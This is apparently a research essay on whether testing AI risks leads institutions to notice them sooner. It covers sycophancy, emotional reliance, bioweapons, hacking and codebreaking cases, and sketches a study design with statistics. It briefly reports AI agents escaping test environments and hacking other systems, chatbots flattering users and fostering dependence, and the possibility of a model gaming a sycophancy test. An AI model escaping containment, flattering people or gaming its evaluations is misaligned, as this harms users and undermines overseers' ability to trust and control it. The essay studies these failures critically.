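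OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback. It therefore took about three days to notice the problem. Outside authorities took much longer to respond. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports on a letter dated December 9, 228 days after the rollout ended, that told companies to reduce harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

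The lag was only three days because the failure was obvious. Anyone who asked for an opinion could see the flattery, and OpenAI was watching how people used the update. If the change had slowly made some users more dependent on the chatbot, a weekend of monitoring would probably have missed it.

### Emotional reliance

A regulator acted on emotional harm from chatbots before researchers had a public benchmark for it. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that people can set up as a friend or romantic partner. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied partly on journalists' tests that suggested risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante also found that Replika did not verify users' ages or block those who said they were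 underage.

The order only partly recognised the risk of dependence. The Garante argued that features meant to change a user's mood could increase the danger to vulnerable people, but its legal case concerned personal data, especially children's. Italy later fined the company. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, lists the lack of a legal basis for using the data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. The company could fix all of these and its chatbot could still encourage adults to depend on it.

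OpenAI had a warning in August 2024. According to Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*, the company wrote in GPT-4o's system card that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming connections with the model. The 14-year-old Character.AI user died the same year.

Several tests followed in 2025. In March, DarkBench included prompts on whether a chatbot tries to foster friendship in misleading ways, and GPT-4o did so 84% of the time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, used questionnaires to measure users' loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and signs of addiction. In August, *INTIMA* reported that all the models it tested encouraged companionship, and that they set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable.

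None of these tests was part of OpenAI's release process that summer. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, OpenAI said emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October 27, gives results for a test of emotional reliance that did not exist when the August model launched. On that test, 50.7% of the August model's answers complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 97.6% for the version released on October 3.

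Part of that improvement probably comes from how OpenAI built the test. It chose cases on which its existing models did badly, so almost any substantial change could have raised the score. A comparison by clinicians is more persuasive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

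The October announcement also shows how a rare problem can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. The company said it would test every future release for emotional reliance, almost 15 months after warning about it in the GPT-4o card.

Six weeks later, 42 attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards from companies including Character.AI's developer and OpenAI. They wanted safety testing, recall procedures and consumer warnings, and asked the companies to commit to changes by mid-January. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists four cases, besides that of the 14-year-old, in which the officials connected deaths with chatbots.

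### Biological weapons and hacking

Tests of dangerous knowledge were public by 2024, when researchers published WMDP, a benchmark that Kran and colleagues cite. Such tests were also affecting releases by then. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which covered both biological weapons and hacking, the company could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or below after safeguards.

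When OpenAI released GPT-5 a year later, it activated its stronger biological safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Other companies took similar precautions in 2025. There is no known case of AI enabling a serious biological attack, so institutions responded before any such harm occurred.

Early notice of this kind may be a success or a false alarm. The absence of an attack doesn't settle which, because the safeguards may have prevented one, nobody may have tried, or the models may not have been able to help much. Prandi and colleagues found only 17 public questions on such threats, so counting those questions would have missed most of the testing behind the safeguards.

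Hacking had more tests, and attackers were soon using AI. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups used AI in cyberattacks in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations over its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

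The jump came seven months ahead of the trend, which is a forecasting error rather than a delay in detection. Anthropic knew about the jump before it decided who could use the model. Despite heavy testing, people had not predicted when the jump would come, but the testing helped Anthropic recognise it in time to restrict access.

Public tests were a worse source of warning. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says the company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks useless. Armadin benefits from this conclusion because it sells its own testing, but Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about CyberGym. Someone counting hacking benchmarks at the end of 2025 might have concluded that the risk was getting close attention, while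 some of the tests were losing their value.

In late June 2026 the testing company Irregular released a benchmark of tasks such as running code on another machine and reaching a restricted network. US agencies were also working towards an August 1 deadline for a classified process to measure AI models' abilities. Both efforts came after Mythos Preview, so they would count as evidence of good testing today but could not have helped in April.

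### Codebreaking

Hacking tests have long included cryptography puzzles, in which the designer hides a weakness for the competitor to find. Finding a new weakness in a system that experts believe to be secure is a different ability. None of the three company frameworks compared earlier has a separate category for it, though a developer could treat it as part of hacking.

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours to find it, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*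 (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were harmed.

Two more results followed in November. Google DeepMind announced that its agents, with human guidance, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems, which are the basis of several systems meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later, the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

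These responses were fast even though codebreaking had little dedicated testing. This was probably mainly because the organisations that made the discoveries wanted people to know about them. A criminal group or an intelligence agency with the same result would have had strong reason to keep it secret, and the detection lag could have been years. The lag depends on who first uses a new ability, which a count of benchmarks does not measure.

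### Agents leaving test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, in a story Reuters also covered.

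### A test that decides a release

Public tests for sycophancy had existed since 2022, but they played no part in OpenAI's launch decision in April 2025. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time. It could block a launch over a bad result on tests of direct harm by a malicious user, and it used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

The 2024 GPT-4o card has the same division. It limits deployment for risks in the company's safety framework. It also warns about emotional reliance, but no emotional reliance score could stop a release. Counting the subjects in the card would show attention to both risks but not this difference.

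After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said imperfect measures or testers' impressions could be enough, even when trials with users looked good. This promise may matter more than the new sycophancy test, because testers had already sensed the problem in April and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

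OpenAI's new sycophancy test still helped. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so a model could have learned to score well without becoming equally candid in conversation. Early trials with real users found that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real. However, a score in a system card shows that a developer ran a test, but not what score would have delayed the release.

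### Sorting the cases

In the next table, testing counts as early if it came before the first serious case or, where no such case is known, before the first extra safeguards. Notice counts as early if an institution responded before serious harm occurred. The table omits the agent escapes because it is unclear when they first happened.

| | Response before serious harm | Response after serious harm |
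|---|---|---|
| Early tests | Biological weapons, hacking | Sycophancy |
| Late tests or only related ones | Codebreaking, emotional reliance (Italy) | Emotional reliance (OpenAI and US states) |

The cases show no clear link between early testing and early notice, and moving one case would change the overall pattern. Hacking is on the left because of OpenAI's release rule. It would move to the right if only Anthropic's access limits counted as a response, because criminals were already using AI by then. Emotional reliance appears twice because institutions responded to it more than two years apart.

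Whether a risk had tests that could affect a release better matches how early developers responded to it. Biological weapons and hacking had such tests early, and developers responded early. Sycophancy and emotional reliance lacked such tests early on, and OpenAI responded after a failure or a warning. Codebreaking is an exception, because developers noticed it while using their own models for research.

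However, this match is partly circular. A company that lets a test block a release has already recognised the risk, so using the test early is a form of early notice. To learn whether such tests speed up recognition, researchers would need to separate the decision to adopt a test from the response they want to explain. For example, they could check whether a test required by one government led authorities elsewhere to act sooner.

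### Why more cases of this kind would not settle it

All six cases are known because something happened. A risk that a developer found in testing and fixed before release may never have become a story. Suppose institutions notice 20% of risks late, whether or not anyone tests for them. If journalists write mainly about those, nearly every well-known case will involve late notice. A researcher who looks for neglect in these cases will often find it, but will learn nothing about the risks that institutions noticed in time.

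Harm can also lead to new tests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes newer benchmarks such as SYCON Bench, which measures how soon a model gives in to pressure over several turns, and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of a user's self-image. ELEPHANT is closer than DarkBench to the behaviour that caused trouble in April 2025. A count made in 2026 would include these benchmarks, so it would look as if the failure was noticed late even though sycophancy was well tested. The count therefore has to use only tests that existed before the failure.

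Alternatively, the same cause may lead testers to neglect a risk and authorities to notice it late. Both often miss slow, private harms such as dependence on a chatbot. Commercial motives could have the same effect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies' incentives conflict with rigorous research on systems already in use, and that companies often change little after harm occurs. If neglect and late notice do share a cause, a neglected risk will tend to get a slow response, but writing a benchmark for it may not speed up the response.

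Allmendinger and colleagues offer a related explanation for why company filings leave out social harms. A person who suffers discrimination can sometimes hold the company to account, but no single victim can do so when damage to public information affects everyone a little. More testing would measure this harm better but wouldn't give anyone a stronger reason to act on it.

Outside events can also make testing and notice rise or fall together. The OECD finds that media coverage of some AI risks rises steadily while coverage of others comes and goes. Many news stories about chatbots and children could lead researchers to write tests and officials to write letters in the same month. New rules can also make the counts less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies of cybersecurity in which companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after guidance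 in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed. If every company had to publish a test for every listed risk, the number of tests would also no longer show which risks companies took seriously.

Risks that nobody has noticed yet are the hardest problem in measuring how late risks are noticed. Suppose institutions notice six of 12 neglected risks after six months and still haven't noticed the other six after five years. The average lag among the noticed risks is only six months. A study that leaves out the unnoticed risks will therefore make neglect look less harmful than it is, and the bias will be worst where testing has failed most badly.

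People who could respond to an incident may also never hear about it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* tested eight escalation criteria on ten real and constructed examples, including hacking and psychological harm. It found that missing definitions or data prevented the later rules from working. For instance, a rule for reporting serious emotional dependence is little use if a company has never defined dependence or recorded signs of it.

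### A fairer test

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by fixing the rules before they look at what happened. One version would work as follows:

1. **Freeze the list of risks.** Take a published list, such as MIT's, exactly as it stood on a chosen date. Adding a risk later because it has caused a scandal would bring hindsight back in.
2. **Freeze the test counts.** Count only benchmarks and release reports published by that date. Record separately how many public tests each risk has, how many developers report results, and whether any result can block a release.
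3. **Define a serious case.** Set the level of harm in advance, and have people who do not know the test counts search several kinds of source for the earliest event.
4. **Define notice.** List the institutions that count and the actions that qualify, such as a changed release, a binding order or a formal investigation.
5. **Record the lag.** Keep risks that institutions have not noticed, and mark their lag as at least as long as the time observed so far.

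A trial run could usefully freeze the counts at the end of 2024, when sycophancy already had public tests but DarkBench and the failures of 2025 were still to come. But researchers now know how those failures turned out, which could influence their definitions without their realising it. A second study that froze the counts at the end of 2026 and followed the risks from there would be more convincing, but would take years.

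Researchers could start the counts with the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed and the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues listed. They would have to sort these again by type of risk and search separately for weapons tests.

Of Allmendinger and colleagues' 1,901 incidents, 1,036 have a date for when the harm began. The other 865 have only the date under which a database lists them, which may be later. Using a later date would make the detection lag look too short. If neglected risks take longer to reach the databases, the error will be largest for those risks and could hide the effect that the study is meant to detect.

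*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests borrowing methods from disease surveillance, where agencies adjust for late reports and for the number of people exposed. A widely used system will probably produce a serious case sooner, and more people will see it. A chatbot with 500 million users and a specialist tool with 5,000 should therefore not have the same expected delay before a risk is noticed, however many benchmarks each has.

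Whether a risk counts as noticed late can depend solely on which institution the study considers. If "late" means more than 180 days after the first serious case, OpenAI noticed sycophancy in time and the attorneys general noticed it late. The study should therefore report results for developers and public authorities separately, and set the limit, whether 180 days or another number, before anyone calculates a lag.

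### How many risks would it need?

MIT's list has 24 risk types. Suppose researchers split them evenly into neglected risks and others, follow them for several years and get these results:

| | Noticed late | Noticed in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected risks | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Other risks | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Institutions noticed 75% of the neglected risks late, compared with 33% of the others. This looks like a large effect, but chance could produce it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, asks how often a difference this large would appear if neglect made no difference and the 13 late risks fell into the two groups at random. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability that exactly k of the neglected risks are late is:

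P(k) = C(12, k) × C(12, 13 − k) ÷ C(24, 13)

The probabilities for nine, ten, eleven and twelve add up to 124,224 ÷ 2,496,144, or about 0.05. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study would not have shown that neglect makes people notice risks later.

Reclassifying one disputed risk could make the result statistically significant. With ten late risks instead of nine in the neglected group, the p-value would fall to 0.036. Whether sycophancy counts as late, for example, depends on whose response the researchers use.

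A study of 24 risks could also easily miss a real effect of this size. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, it would find a statistically significant difference only about 42% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 52 risks, 26 in each group. A null result from 24 risks would therefore be poor evidence that neglect is harmless.

Splitting the list of risks more finely would increase the count, but it would add less information than the larger count suggests. Fake images of adults and fake images of children might become separate risks, yet the same technology and news stories affect both. Collecting more incidents has a similar limit. Allmendinger and colleagues have 1,901 matched incidents, but these cover only 22 risk types, and all incidents of the same type have the same benchmark count at a given date.

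Following several developers would help somewhat. Five developers and 24 risks give 120 combinations, but developers read the same research and face many of the same regulators. If the correlation between developers' results for the same risk is 0.5, the effective number of observations is:

120 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 40

That is better than 24 but still short of 52. Using the length of each lag, instead of only sorting risks into late and in time, would make better use of the data. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, uses these lengths and can include risks that institutions have not yet noticed. It would not rule out a common cause, though, and with so few risks researchers could adjust reliably for only one or two other factors, such as severity or the number of users.

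A funder with money for half of a list of equally good proposals for new benchmarks could deal with the common cause more directly by choosing among them at random. It could then compare how soon developers and authorities responded to the risks covered by the funded and unfunded proposals. Neither commercial motives nor media attention could influence which risks got a benchmark from the programme. The funder would still need about 50 proposals to have a good chance of detecting even the large effect in the example, and it would have to exclude from the draw any benchmark too urgent to leave to chance.
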